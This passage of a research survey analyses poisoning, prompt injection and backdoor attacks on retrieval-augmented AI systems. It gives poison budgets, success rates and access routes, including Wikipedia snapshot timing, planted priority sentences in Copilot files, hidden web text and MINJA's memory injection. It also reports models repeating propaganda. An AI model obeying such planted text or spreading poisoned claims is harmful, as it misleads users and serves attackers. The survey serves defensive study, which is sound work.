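Each question had five planted texts and the system retrieved five texts, so precision, recall and F1 are equal. An F1 of 0.73 therefore means that, on average, 73% of the texts in the generator's context were planted. The table compares the commands with the black-box version of PoisonedRAG.

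| Questions | Commands: F1 | Commands: success | PoisonedRAG: F1 | PoisonedRAG: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.73 | 62% | 0.96 | 97% |
| MS MARCO | 0.75 | 71% | 0.89 | 91% |
| HotpotQA | 0.99 | 93% | 1.00 | 99% |

Much of PoisonedRAG's 35-percentage-point lead over prompt injection on Natural Questions seems to come from retrieval, so the lead is weak evidence that generators accept false claims much more readily than they follow commands. The retriever returned fewer of the commands than of the false claims on that dataset. On HotpotQA, it returned almost all of both, and the lead shrank to six points. MS MARCO falls between the two in both retrieval and attack success.

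Retrieval explains only part of the gap. On Natural Questions, the false passages that did not begin with the question filled 48% of the context, less than the commands did, but succeeded more often, in 69% of cases.

A further test fixed how many of the generator's five texts came from PoisonedRAG. On Natural Questions, the attack succeeded 84% of the time with three planted texts and 90% with four. Commands filled 3.65 of the five places on average, so if they were equally persuasive, their success rate should have been near that range, but it was only 62%. This estimate is rough because the average may include questions for which the retriever returned few or no commands.

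The results suggest that planted commands work nearly as well as false claims when they fill the context, but lose more of their effect when genuine texts are present. This may be because the model can take its answer from a genuine passage and ignore the command, whereas a false passage competes as evidence. The comparison used PaLM 2, a model from 2023. Newer models trained to rank instructions by source may resist planted commands better.

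A command's success also depends heavily on how readily the model follows instructions. Peng and colleagues tried three published commands for making a system repeat its retrieved documents. Before fine-tuning, these succeeded between 9.2% and 73.2% of the time with Llama 3.1 8B, depending on the command and the questions, but never more than 1% of the time with Gemma-2B. Fine-tuning Llama on medical questions reduced the overlap between its output and the documents by about a third on average.

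PoisonedRAG's success rates varied much less between generators than those in Peng and colleagues' tests. The comparison is loose, because Peng and colleagues tested user commands to copy the documents, while PoisonedRAG tested planted texts meant to produce a wrong answer.

Injected instructions may also be easier to detect. Zou and colleagues cite earlier studies in which detectors caught most of them and seldom flagged harmless text.

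### Attacks that fit several labels

Tran and colleagues classify Phantom as a backdoor attack, but its planted document also fits their categories of corpus poisoning and prompt injection. DisarmRAG combines these methods further, because its attacker edits the retriever's weights and plants both false passages and instructions.

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang deliberately do not treat attack names as mutually exclusive. They note that even "prompt injection" doesn't specify an important detail, the source of the instruction, which can be the user, a retrieved document, a stored memory or a tool's output.

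One attack can also strengthen another. Peng and colleagues gave the three published commands to their backdoored Gemma model without the trigger. On one set of medical questions, the commands succeeded 1.0%, 0.2% and 0.4% of the time with the original model, and 19.4%, 16.0% and 18.0% of the time with the backdoored model. Fine-tuning alone does not explain the increase, since the rates were 0.0%, 0.0% and 0.6% after fine-tuning on clean data. Peng and colleagues suspect that the poisoned examples taught the model a general tendency to repeat its context.

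An operator investigating one of those leaks would find a command but no trigger, and would reasonably call it prompt injection. That label would be correct, but it would miss the poisoned training that made the command work. The result also shows that a backdoor can affect inputs without the trigger, even when the model's ordinary accuracy looks normal.

A single attack can therefore belong to more than one category. The categories are closer to mutually exclusive for individual components, because a particular model's weights have either changed or stayed the same. An operator can check whether the retriever's weights have changed, do the same for the generator, and then consider what the planted text does.

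### What a defender gains from each label

An operator who diagnoses corpus poisoning needs to look for a text, find out how it entered the store and check which other answers it influenced. If the text is a command that the assistant read once and discarded, the store may contain nothing to delete. If the assistant saved the page containing the command, deleting one user's conversation leaves the source of the problem in place.

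Calling an attack "indirect prompt injection" focuses attention on what a command could make the system do. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend keeping retrieved content separate from instructions and giving the system only the privileges it needs. If the town's assistant has no access to email, a planted command cannot make it email residents' documents to an attacker, but the assistant can still repeat a false closing time from a poisoned document.

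When a model's weights have changed, the term "backdoor" is useful because it points to the model's supplier or training data as the place to investigate. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend signing model files to guard against tampering in the supply chain, and running safety tests after fine-tuning. Rewording the prompt may help very little. Peng and colleagues told their backdoored Gemma model not to repeat anything from the context, and the rate of copied documents fell only from 97.0% to 94.6%. Blocking outputs that closely matched the documents reduced that rate to zero, but paraphrased documents still got through 43.0% of the time, compared with 65.4% without a defence.

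A BALD attack can look like ordinary corpus poisoning, because the dangerous decisions stop once an operator deletes the marked text. But the generator still has its backdoor, so the attacker can trigger it again by adding another accurate text with the same word and a different scene, without retraining the model. Adding clean texts to the context does not reliably prevent the attack either. Jiao and colleagues found that two clean examples mostly restored normal behaviour in PaLM 2, but the attack on GPT-3.5 still succeeded almost every time even with ten.

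## How much poison each kind of attack needs

Researchers often state poison budgets as percentages. PoisonedRAG plants five texts per question in a store of 2,681,468 texts, or about 0.00019%. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) put a backdoor into a language model by poisoning 0.00016% of its training tokens. These are two of the best-known figures, and they are close only by coincidence. They use different units, and the two attacks give the attacker very different things. In both cases, the percentage is also a poor guide to how hard the attack is.

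### A fixed number of training documents

Earlier studies of poisoned pretraining assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more data, so under that assumption the attack becomes harder as models grow. Souly and colleagues tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered through the data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount of data, and ran every configuration three times, for a total of 72 models.

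Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. The aim was to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. An attack counted as a success if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise was above 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100.

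The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the standard training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The percentage fell by a factor of more than 20, but the result stayed the same. This may be because larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset the extra clean data.

The pattern also held for a different behaviour, switching from English to German, in the 6.9-billion-parameter model Pythia. Souly and colleagues varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples the model had trained on. Packing many of them into the same batch made each one less effective, perhaps because the model received fewer separate updates from poisoned data.

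The tests covered only simple behaviours, in models of up to 13 billion parameters. A backdoor that makes an agent take a particular harmful action in a particular situation might need more documents.

Fine-tuning took fewer examples. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them, using datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples. For a given number of poisoned examples, the size of the dataset made little difference. They summarised the results with a fitted curve:

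ASR = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β)

Here n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples. The success rate stays constant only if 0.86^β × log n does. Growing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples multiplies log n by 5/3, which three or four more poisoned examples offset. Souly and colleagues warn that other equations could fit the same data, so the curve should not be extrapolated far beyond it.

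Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples made GPT-3.5 Turbo switch to German after the trigger more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The learning rate, which sets how far each example moves the weights, mattered much more than the size of the dataset. In the smallest dataset, the number of poisoned examples needed rose from 20 at the highest learning rate to 90 at the lowest.

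These results weaken one argument that the retrieval store is easier to attack than the training set. The argument rests on Hashemi Natanzi and Tang's observation that a large training set can dilute a trigger, which the store cannot do. If a fixed number of documents is enough, dilution protects the training set very little. Zhou and colleagues' doubts about attacks that need 5% of the data may also be misplaced, but those doubts concerned preference training, which Souly and colleagues did not test.

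### One answer, or every copy of a model

Five PoisonedRAG texts produce one false answer to one question in one system. When Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 rephrase the target questions, the black-box texts still produced the false answer for 79% to 93% of the new versions, depending on the dataset. The texts have almost no effect on questions about other subjects, or on other operators' systems unless they get into those stores too.

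The 250 pretraining documents implant a behaviour in every copy of the model, whatever system it runs in and whatever else the prompt contains. However, somebody has to supply the trigger, and in this case the model responds with gibberish, which most attackers would find less useful than a false answer of their choosing.

Poisoning the store takes five texts per question, so targeting 50 questions takes 250 texts, the same number of documents as the pretraining backdoor. An attacker who wants to change only a handful of answers therefore needs far fewer documents by poisoning the store. Beyond 50 questions, poisoning the store takes more documents than the backdoor, because every new question needs new texts.

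Counting documents makes the two attacks look more alike than they are, because the documents differ in length. Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, whereas Zou and colleagues describe their few texts per question as hundreds of tokens in total. At under 1,000 tokens per question, the 420,000 tokens in 250 of Souly and colleagues' documents would cover more than 400 questions. Attacks that plant a single text per question, such as CorruptRAG and AuthChain, need only 50 texts for 50 questions.

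### Why the size of the store matters so little

Souly and colleagues found in experiments that the amount of clean training data hardly matters. The top-k rule leads to much the same conclusion for retrieval, because a planted text competes only with the highest-scoring clean texts for the question. In the town's store, k is 2 and the planted text P scores 0.94 for the library question. Adding a million texts about other subjects, all scoring below 0.80, would leave P in second place, but adding one notice about Saturday hours that scores 0.95 would push P into third place and out of the context.

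Zou and colleagues also ran their attack on a store of 21,015,324 Wikipedia passages, almost eight times the size of the one they used for Natural Questions. They again planted five texts per question. The black-box attack succeeded on 95% of the Natural Questions targets, compared with 97% in the smaller store. The five texts made up 0.000024% of the larger store, about an eighth of their share of the smaller one, but this percentage is a misleading measure of the attack's efficiency because it fell only as a result of the store being larger.

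A larger store can still be harder to poison if the extra documents include good texts about the target question. Doubling a hospital's archive by adding invoices, for example, would not protect its advice on drug doses.

### How k and the clean texts change the budget

Getting one planted text into the top k may not be enough for an attack to succeed, since the generator may also receive clean texts that contradict it. Zou and colleagues measured this by setting how many of the generator's five texts were planted and filling the rest with clean ones. The table shows the success rate of the black-box attack.

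| Planted texts among the five | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

One poisoned text per question works about half the time, and the other four mostly make the attack more reliable. An attacker who doesn't care which answers are wrong would do better to spread the texts across more questions. At the Natural Questions success rates, 250 texts produce about 48 false answers if the attacker plants five for each of 50 questions, and about 120 if the attacker plants one for each of 250 questions. An attacker with one particular target, such as a company's solvency, has reason to plant all five.

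The number of poisoned texts an attack needs depends on k, the number of texts the system retrieves. When Zou and colleagues kept k at 5 and varied the number of planted texts, success rose until there were five and then levelled off, because the context had no room for more. When they planted five texts and raised k above 5, success fell as clean texts joined the planted ones in the context.

The planted share of the context seems to matter more than the number of planted texts. On HotpotQA, attacks succeeded 54% of the time with one planted text in five, and 41% of the time with five in fifty. Planting more texts at k = 50 raised the success rate again, which also fits this explanation. If it is right, an attacker who wants three fifths of the context needs three texts per question when k is 5 and twelve when k is 20, so targeting 50 questions at k = 20 would take 600 texts. This estimate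 is rough, since a generator may treat a long context differently from a short one.

The quality of the clean texts matters too. In one failed attack, the target question was who wrote "What Child Is This?" and the planted texts named John Newton. The retriever also returned a clean passage that named the real author, William Chatterton Dix, and GPT-4 answered correctly. If the other retrieved passages had been about different carols, nothing in the context would have contradicted the planted claim. Zhang, Chen and colleagues' count of relevant texts suggests that this would be the case for many questions. The easiest targets are therefore questions that the store covers thinly, and a large k gives little protection if the extra texts are irrelevant to the question.

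### Covering many questions with a few passages

An attacker would need less poison per question if one passage could be retrieved for many questions. *GASLITEing the Retrieval* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2024) measures how well this can work. In its attack, GASLITE, the attacker takes a statement they want people to see and adds a string of 100 tokens, optimised using the retriever's weights. The optimisation moves the passage's vector towards the average vector of a group of sample questions, as in the attack by Zhong and colleagues.

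Ben-Tov and Sharif tested nine retrievers on MS MARCO's 8.8 million passages, with three levels of ambition.

| Target | Planted passages | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One known question | 1 | Ranked first for all 50 questions tested, with all nine retrievers |
| Unseen questions about one subject, such as Harry Potter | 10 | In the top 10 for more than half of the questions on average, with six of the nine retrievers |
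| Unseen questions about anything | 100 | In the top 10 for 5% to 20% of the questions, with most retrievers |

An attacker can target a subject with ten poisoned passages, about 0.0001% of the store. These passages also work on questions the attacker has never seen, as long as the attacker has examples of what people ask about the subject. PoisonedRAG uses five texts per question, so ten texts would cover two questions.

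Attacking questions on every topic is much harder, because no single passage can have a vector close to those of both tax questions and football questions. One passage had no success on general questions. Ben-Tov and Sharif also estimated what more passages could achieve by simulating a perfect attack, in which each passage's vector is the average of the vectors in its group of questions. The simulation suggests that coverage would keep growing with as many as 1,000 passages, only about 0.01% of the store.

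These passage counts achieve a weaker result than PoisonedRAG's five texts, because the experiments measured whether a passage was retrieved, not whether a generator repeated its claim. If ten passages are split among groups of questions, the retriever might return only one of them for a given question, and the generator would receive it alongside nine clean texts. The attacker also needs the retriever's weights, which the black-box version of PoisonedRAG does not require.

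The number of poisoned texts an attack needs also depends on the retriever. With Contriever, a single GASLITE passage reached the top 10 for every unseen question about a subject. Ben-Tov and Sharif consider Contriever unusually easy to attack, and found that retrievers scoring texts by dot product were more vulnerable than those using cosine similarity. Many studies of planted documents, including Phantom and BadRAG, relied on Contriever, so the numbers they report for reaching many questions are probably too low for other systems. PoisonedRAG's figure of five texts is more likely to hold for other retrievers, since the attack worked about as well with ANCE.

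Older figures may also overstate how well these attacks work. Zhong and colleagues' 500 passages reached the top 20 for at least half of the questions. In Ben-Tov and Sharif's tests on general questions, 100 passages made with the same method reached the top 10 for less than 6%. The smaller number of passages and the shorter list explain some of the gap. But Zhong and colleagues also assumed that the attacker could feed chosen tokens straight into the retriever, whereas a real attacker can only plant text. The retriever may split that text into different tokens from those the attacker optimised, which makes the passage much less likely to be retrieved.

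### Poisoned examples in a retriever's training

For a backdoored retriever, the poison consists of training pairs. In *Backdoor in the Loop*, Xu and colleagues poisoned 2,752 of the 30,252 training examples, or 9.1%, for each backdoor that hid evidence. Comparing this share with 0.00016% is misleading, because their attacker trains the retriever before giving it away, so adding poisoned examples takes very little effort and there is no reason to use as few as possible. The harder part is finding an operator willing to install the file.

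The share of training data that must be poisoned limits an attacker only when somebody else runs the training. The attack by Long and colleagues requires both altering the victim's training pairs and adding passages to the store; they altered 20% of the pairs and added 10,000 passages. Peng and colleagues poisoned 5% of a generator's fine-tuning data to make it leak documents. The researchers chose all three amounts, which are not minimums. Souly and colleagues found that for language models, the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. If that also holds for retrievers, an attack on a large training set might need to poison much less than 20%. This needs its own test because contrastive training, used for retrievers, compares poisoned pairs with one another inside a batch. In Long and colleagues' experiments, that alone changed the success rate several-fold.

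### How long the poison lasts

The same amount of poison is also more useful to an attacker if its effect lasts. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) distinguishes a backdoor learned in a model's weights from an implant in a retrieval store or an agent's memory. Both can stay hidden until triggered, but they persist differently.

Poisoned text in the store keeps working until somebody deletes it, better texts outrank it, or the operator changes to a retriever that ranks it lower. A backdoor in a model's weights can weaken with further training, even if nobody knows it is there. Souly and colleagues found that further pretraining on clean data slowly weakened the German backdoor. Fine-tuning on at least 100 German questions with English answers cut its success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and similar training brought it close to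 zero in Pythia.

That training targeted the exact behaviour the backdoor produced, and a developer who didn't know about the backdoor might not think to do this. Souly and colleagues also cite Hubinger and colleagues, who found that backdoors were more likely to survive in larger models, and they do not claim that their own attack would survive the safety training of a commercial model. The figure of 250 documents therefore applies to a backdoor at the end of pretraining, and a backdoor that reaches users could need more.

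The table compares the poison budgets. Except for the pretraining figure, where 100 documents failed, each is an amount that worked, not necessarily the minimum needed.

| Stage | Unit | Budget | Reach | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval store, one question (PoisonedRAG) | Texts per question | 5, or 1 in later attacks | One answer in one system | Until someone deletes the texts or better ones outrank them |
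| Retrieval store, one subject (GASLITE) | Passages per subject | 10 | Search results for many unseen questions on the subject | The same |
| Retrieval store, all subjects (GASLITE) | Passages per store | 100 | Search results for 5–20% of questions, with most retrievers | The same |
| Retriever training (*Backdoor in the Loop*) | Training examples | 2,752, or 9.1% | Questions with the trigger, in every system that installs the retriever | Until the operator replaces the retriever; further training may not be enough |
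| Generator pretraining | Documents | 250 | Prompts with the trigger, in every copy of the model | Until later training removes it, if it does |
| Generator fine-tuning (GPT-3.5 Turbo, switch to German) | Training examples | 50–90 | Prompts with the trigger, in every copy of the fine-tuned model | Much weaker after 50–100 corrective examples |

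## How attackers get text into a retrieval store

An attacker who needs only one to five texts per question still has to get them into the store. He and colleagues doubt that outsiders can often do this, because many stores are internal and controlled. Whether they are right depends on where the store gets its text. Some systems search public web pages, while others index staff files, customers' emails or an agent's records of its own conversations, and different people can write to each. A backdoored retriever enters the system separately, when the operator installs it.

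### Web pages

When a system searches the web, anyone who can publish a web page can effectively write to its store. The attacker needs a page that ranks highly for the target question, published on their own website or through an account on someone else's. A search engine may demote a page that looks like spam, but nobody has to confirm that a page is true before it appears in the results.

Schneier, in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a false article that ranked technology reporters by how good they were at eating hot dogs, with himself first. Less than 24 hours later, leading chatbots, including Google's Gemini, were repeating the claim. The article had no competing sources on its subject. Developers don't retrain their models overnight, so the chatbots almost certainly found the page by searching, although Schneier's title describes this as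 poisoning training data.

Systems such as ChatGPT and Perplexity cite web pages so that users can check their answers, but attackers can also use the citations to choose where to publish. *The RAG Paradox* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack that does this. The attacker notes which of the cited sites accept contributions from anyone, collects documents from them, and publishes altered versions on the same sites. A language model writes the altered versions, keeping much of the original vocabulary but reversing the claims. The attacker doesn't need to know the retriever, the contents of the store or the users' questions.

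Choi and colleagues tested the attack on the live ChatGPT and Perplexity services, with five questions per subject. The subjects were either rare species or invented people whose profiles the researchers had first published on sites such as LinkedIn and Blogger.

| Subject | ChatGPT: planted text retrieved | ChatGPT: accuracy | Perplexity: planted text retrieved | Perplexity: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
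| Invented people | 99% | 100% → 5% | 99% | 100% → 35% |
| Rare species | 20% | 100% → 85% | 40% | 100% → 85% |

The results for invented people are close to a worst case, because the researchers had written everything on the web about them, so no independent source could contradict the planted text. Real species were also described on other pages, and when Perplexity found conflicting descriptions of a frog's snout, it reported the conflict instead of choosing the false description. The researchers had told both systems to compare sources and prefer reliable ones, which most users wouldn't think to do.

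Attacks are also less effective when the attacker doesn't know the questions. In offline tests on HotpotQA, Choi and colleagues altered randomly chosen documents and added them to the store. Accuracy fell by nearly 21% with Contriever, but only by about 2% to 4% with the other retrievers.

An operator could hide citations to keep attackers from seeing which sources a chatbot uses. But then users couldn't tell that an answer about a person came from a profile somebody created last week, and an attacker could still guess that the chatbot retrieves from Wikipedia.

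### Propaganda that chatbots cite

The hot-dog article and the invented people were demonstrations. Evidence from real propaganda campaigns is harder to interpret, because a chatbot can cite a false page even if the publisher didn't intend it for chatbots.

*GEO for Geopolitics*, published in July 2026 by the British think tank Demos, examined how five AI models treated claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice. Yevgeny Prigozhin, who led the Russian mercenary group Wagner, created the foundation in 2021, and the European Union and the United States have sanctioned it. According to *Krievija mērķtiecīgi “indē” mākslīgo intelektu*, an article on the Latvian news site Jauns.lv, the researchers selected 50 claims from ten of the foundation's articles, including the claim that Ukraine uses the remains of dead soldiers in meat products. They wrote prompts about the claims in English, German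 and French for models from xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral.

All five models cited the foundation as a source. In *AI Manipulation*, the study's co-author Carl Miller puts the total at 3,000 responses. In 16.6% of them, the model endorsed the claims, repeated them uncritically or treated them as a legitimate part of the debate. In another 30.9%, it discussed the subject without warning the user about the source, and in 52% it rejected the claims. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that ChatGPT draws on many public sources, cites them openly and filters harmful content.

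Demos uses the term "RAG poisoning" for this threat, but these figures measure how models handled the foundation's articles, not why the foundation wrote them. The foundation is older than ChatGPT, so Prigozhin can't have set it up to influence chatbots, although its later articles could have been written for that purpose. The "GEO" in the title stands for generative engine optimisation, the business of making content more likely to appear in AI answers. Miller counts more than 50 companies in this industry. Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU sanctioned outlet* (2026) describes signs that Russia "could make use of" it in the future.

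flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG*, a critical blog post, accepts that chatbots went along with leading questions about invented stories roughly one time in six. It rejects the further claim that Russia deliberately rigged websites to make AI models repeat lies. The criticism is fair as far as intent goes. The prompts also started from the foundation's own stories, so they show how a model responds once somebody raises such a story, and not how often ordinary users encounter one. For an operator, though, the publisher's intent makes little difference, because the system retrieved a hostile source and often failed to say so.

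According to InternetUA, NewsGuard, which monitors the reliability of news sites, reported in early 2025 that the Russian Pravda network was deliberately flooding the web with Kremlin narratives so that language models would use them. In an earlier audit, from July 2024, NewsGuard tested ten leading models on narratives from Storm-1516, a Russian influence operation. Lawfare reports that the models repeated these narratives 31.75% of the time and failed to recognise that sites such as the "Boston Times" were Russian propaganda.

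Such pages get through partly because little else has been written about their subjects. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) examines "data voids", topics with little or no mainstream coverage. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each gave 128 answers on contested topics, and about 70% of each model's answers repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites. This rate is not comparable with Demos's 16.6%, because GDI looked for subjects where the models would find little else. But it is consistent with the difference between invented people and rare species in Choi and colleagues' tests. On the open web, an attacker may find it easier to choose a subject nobody covers than to outrank established sources on a popular one.

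A propaganda page can also stay available for years, because the attacker controls the site. The five models cited Prigozhin's foundation even though it was under sanctions. A chatbot's operator can block the site, but then has to watch for the same articles at a new address.

### Pages that anyone can edit

An attacker who adds text to Wikipedia benefits from the site's established reputation but can't control how long the text stays. Anyone can edit most articles, and other editors usually check a change only after it appears. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini et al., 2023) estimates how often an attacker could get around that check by timing the edit.

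Carlini and colleagues studied how an attacker could use Wikipedia to poison training data. Developers who train on Wikipedia generally use a snapshot, a copy of the whole encyclopedia, which Wikipedia made twice a month at the time of the study. If a false edit is live when an article is copied, it stays in the snapshot even if an editor removes it from the page minutes later. Each snapshot took nearly a day to make, but the articles were copied in a predictable order, so the researchers could usually predict when an article would be copied to within about half an hour.

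An edit can fail by coming too late, after the copy, or too early, so that an editor reverts it first. For a set of articles D, the share of edits that succeed is therefore

(1/|D|) Σᵢ (1 − Lᵢ)(1 − Rᵢ)

Lᵢ is 1 if the edit to article i comes too late to be copied and 0 otherwise, and Rᵢ is the probability that an editor reverts the edit before the copy. To estimate R, the researchers studied reverts on the English Wikipedia over 18 months and found that about 32% of them came more than an hour after the edit. With the best timing, the formula gives 6.5%.

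The exact time of each copy is uncertain, so Carlini and colleagues made their estimate conservative. They counted an edit as too late if it came after the earliest possible time, yet required it to survive until the latest possible time. They also allowed the attacker only one attempt per article. But they left out limits on how fast one person can edit and bans on suspicious addresses, which they acknowledge would probably keep a real attacker below 6.5% of the encyclopedia. They made no edits themselves, so nobody has tested the figure directly. By the same method, they found 22 of 35 other language editions easier to poison than the English one. The median across the editions was 8.2% and the maximum was 25.3%. Smaller editions take less time to copy, which makes the timing easier to predict.

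The 6.5% figure applies to retrieval only when the operator builds the store from a snapshot, as Karpukhin and colleagues did. The false edit then stays in the store until the operator replaces the snapshot. If a chatbot reads the live article instead, the attacker doesn't need to time the edit carefully, but the edit can affect answers only until somebody reverts it, or longer if a search engine keeps a copy.

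An attacker may need to add very little text. Indicator's *Show & Tell how to poison AI research agents* describes work by Hal Triedman, Tingwei Zhang and Vitaly Shmatikov on agents that search the web and write reports. They found that such agents often rely on a handful of Reddit and Wikipedia pages for an entire topic, however the user words the question. When the researchers appended as few as 13 words to one of these pages, the agents recommended nonexistent products, such as a cryptocurrency called BananaCoin. A moderator might remove such text, but a short addition to a long page may be easy to overlook.

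### Shared files, messages and insiders

Inside an organisation, most people who create documents can write to the retrieval store. *ConfusedPilot* (RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack by an employee on Copilot for Microsoft 365, which answers questions from a company's files. The attacker could save files in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing system, and shared a planted file with the victim, but could not change the victim's other files or Copilot's software. Copilot was a "confused deputy", the security term for a program that someone with few privileges tricks into misusing its greater privileges.

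In one example, a saleswoman writes a false report of falling sales to contradict her manager's genuine one. With the false report alone, Copilot presented both versions and linked to both documents, which would have exposed her. When she added a sentence claiming that her document took priority over all others, Copilot left out the genuine report. Another added sentence made Copilot omit the link to her file, and a false confidentiality notice made it refuse to answer. These additions are planted instructions, so a generator trained to ignore commands in documents might present both reports again. The tests date from 2024, and Microsoft may have changed Copilot since.

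No one at the company had to approve the file. SharePoint restricts who can save a document but doesn't check whether its sales figures are true. Copilot's answers changed after 74 seconds when the store held 100 genuine documents on the subject and one planted document, and after just under seven minutes when it held 500 genuine and 50 planted. Suppressing links and forcing refusals took longer, up to about twelve minutes. RoyChowdhury and colleagues measured these delays but don't report a success rate over many different questions.

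An insider who plants a file risks discovery because it carries an author's name, so they may want to delete it quickly. Copilot kept using a planted file for about 42 seconds after the attacker deleted it. When the attacker removed only the false text and left the file in place, Copilot kept using that text for about 74 seconds. An employee who questions Copilot in that short time may copy the false figures into a new report. Copilot can then retrieve them from that report, which bears the innocent employee's name.

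Outsiders can also write to internal stores if the organisation indexes what they send. IT Pro's *Trust your AI agents?* lists support tickets, email footers, Slack and Teams messages, shared documents and knowledge base articles as ways in. Suppose a resident of the town writes to complain that the library now closes at noon on Saturdays. A clerk replies that this is wrong and closes the ticket. If the website's assistant searches old tickets, the complaint can have the same effect as text P. The clerk read it to answer one resident, without deciding whether the website should repeat it to others. The false claim becomes searchable the next time the software indexes the tickets, and it may remain so for as long as the town keeps its correspondence.

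### Text that readers cannot see

Even a careful reader can miss planted text, because the text a system indexes may differ from what the reader sees. Before indexing a web page or PDF, software converts it to plain text. The conversion can discard colours, font sizes and layout while keeping the words, including any the attacker has made invisible on the page. The white text in OWASP's résumé example works this way. Xu and colleagues also list PhantomText, an attack toolkit that hides content at the step where a system loads its files.

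In 2026 the security company Forcepoint used a travel assistant to demonstrate the problem, IT Pro reports. The attacker made a web page that looked like a normal advisory on emergency travel bookings and designed it to rank well in searches. The page also contained text that human visitors could not see. The assistant's browser tool downloaded the whole page, and a separate program extracted both the visible and the hidden text. The language model received only this extracted text, so it could not distinguish the hidden words from the visible ones.

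An attacker who hides text in a file or web page still needs the organisation to accept the file or the assistant to open the page. Hiding the text makes staff review a weaker defence against poisoning, unless the reviewers read the extracted text instead of the original document.

### Memories written through conversation

Forcepoint's travel assistant also had a long-term memory, where it saved the hidden text as a useful fact. When a user later asked for travel advice, the assistant recommended the attacker's fake booking provider. Closing the original conversation would not have removed the text from memory. Forcepoint warns that such false information can resurface months later, but its demonstration shows only that the attack is possible, not how often it happens. David Kasabji of the security company Conscia says in IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* that security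 researchers, not criminals, have been the main users of the technique so far.

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes MINJA, an attack that an ordinary user can carry out by talking to the agent, without a web page. The agents in the study save each question together with the reasoning that answered it, and retrieve similar records as examples for later questions. MINJA's attacker gets the agent to write the malicious records itself, whereas AgentPoison's attacker adds them directly.

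One target is an agent that looks up medical records. The attacker wants it to retrieve patient B's prescriptions whenever somebody asks about patient A. The attacker asks ordinary questions about A and adds a false explanation that A's data are now filed under B. The agent follows the explanation and saves the question with its reasoning. The attacker then repeats the process, shortening the explanation each time, while the agent imitates its earlier saved entries. The final entry contains a normal question about A and reasoning that leads to B. When another user asks about A, the agent retrieves this entry and makes the same substitution.

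For each pair of names, Dong and colleagues used 10 or 15 attack questions and mixed them with 30 or 50 questions from other users. The table shows how often the agent saved the false reasoning and how often it later applied that reasoning to another user's question.

| Agent and target | False record saved | Later question misdirected |
|---|---|---|
| Medical records, patients (GPT-4) | 95.6% | 57.0% |
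| Medical records, medicines (GPT-4) | 98.5% | 90.0% |
| Online shopping (GPT-4) | 96.3% | 77.4% |
| Online shopping (GPT-4o) | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| Multiple-choice questions (GPT-4 and GPT-4o) | 100% | 68.9% |

All these systems had weak checks on what they saved. The medical and multiple-choice agents saved everything. The shopping agent saved only tasks that the user judged successful, but during the attack the user is the attacker. Once saved, a false record can influence the answer to the next similar question.

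The attack's success in a busy service is less certain. When Dong and colleagues raised the number of ordinary questions from 25 to 100, the success rate for patients fell from 68.9% to 31.1%. They suggest this is because questions about different patients are similar, so genuine records can be retrieved instead of the false ones. The rates for medicines and shopping stayed above 80%, but 100 questions is still very few for a working system.

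MINJA also assumes that all users share one memory. Dong and colleagues consider this common and cite ChatGPT's "Improve the model for everyone" setting. But the name suggests that the setting is about training, which would not put one user's records among the examples retrieved for another. If each user has a separate memory, the attacker must first take over the victim's account or plant the text in something the victim's agent reads, as Forcepoint did.

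### Where the doubt about access still holds

The routes differ in how much access an attacker needs and in who can remove the text.

| Route | What the attacker needs | What review there is | When the text becomes searchable | How long it stays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web page | A site or account, and a high search ranking | Spam filtering; no check of facts | Within a day for the hot-dog article | Until the publisher removes it or the operator blocks it |
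| Wikipedia article | The ability to edit | Other editors, usually afterwards | When a system next reads the page or loads a snapshot | Until a revert, or until the operator replaces the snapshot |
| Staff files | Permission to save and share | Permissions; no check of facts | About 1 to 12 minutes in the Copilot tests | Until deletion and for about a minute afterwards |
| Tickets and messages | A way to contact the organisation | Staff who read them in order to reply | At the next indexing | As long as the organisation keeps them indexed |
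| Shared agent memory | A user account | None, or the user's own approval | Once the agent saves the record | Until somebody deletes it or better matches outrank it |

He and colleagues, who raised the doubt about attackers' access, also name web crawling and agents' memories as realistic ways for attackers to reach data. Three of the paper's five authors, Pengfei He, Zhen Xiang and Jiliang Tang, also worked on MINJA, which helps to answer that doubt for agents' memories.

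Access control does little to keep attackers' text out of systems that search the open web, which have no private store to protect, or out of internal stores that index tickets and messages from outside. If only employees can write to the store, access control does keep outsiders away, but the attacker may be an employee or somebody using an employee's account. In a large company, thousands of people may be able to write to the store.

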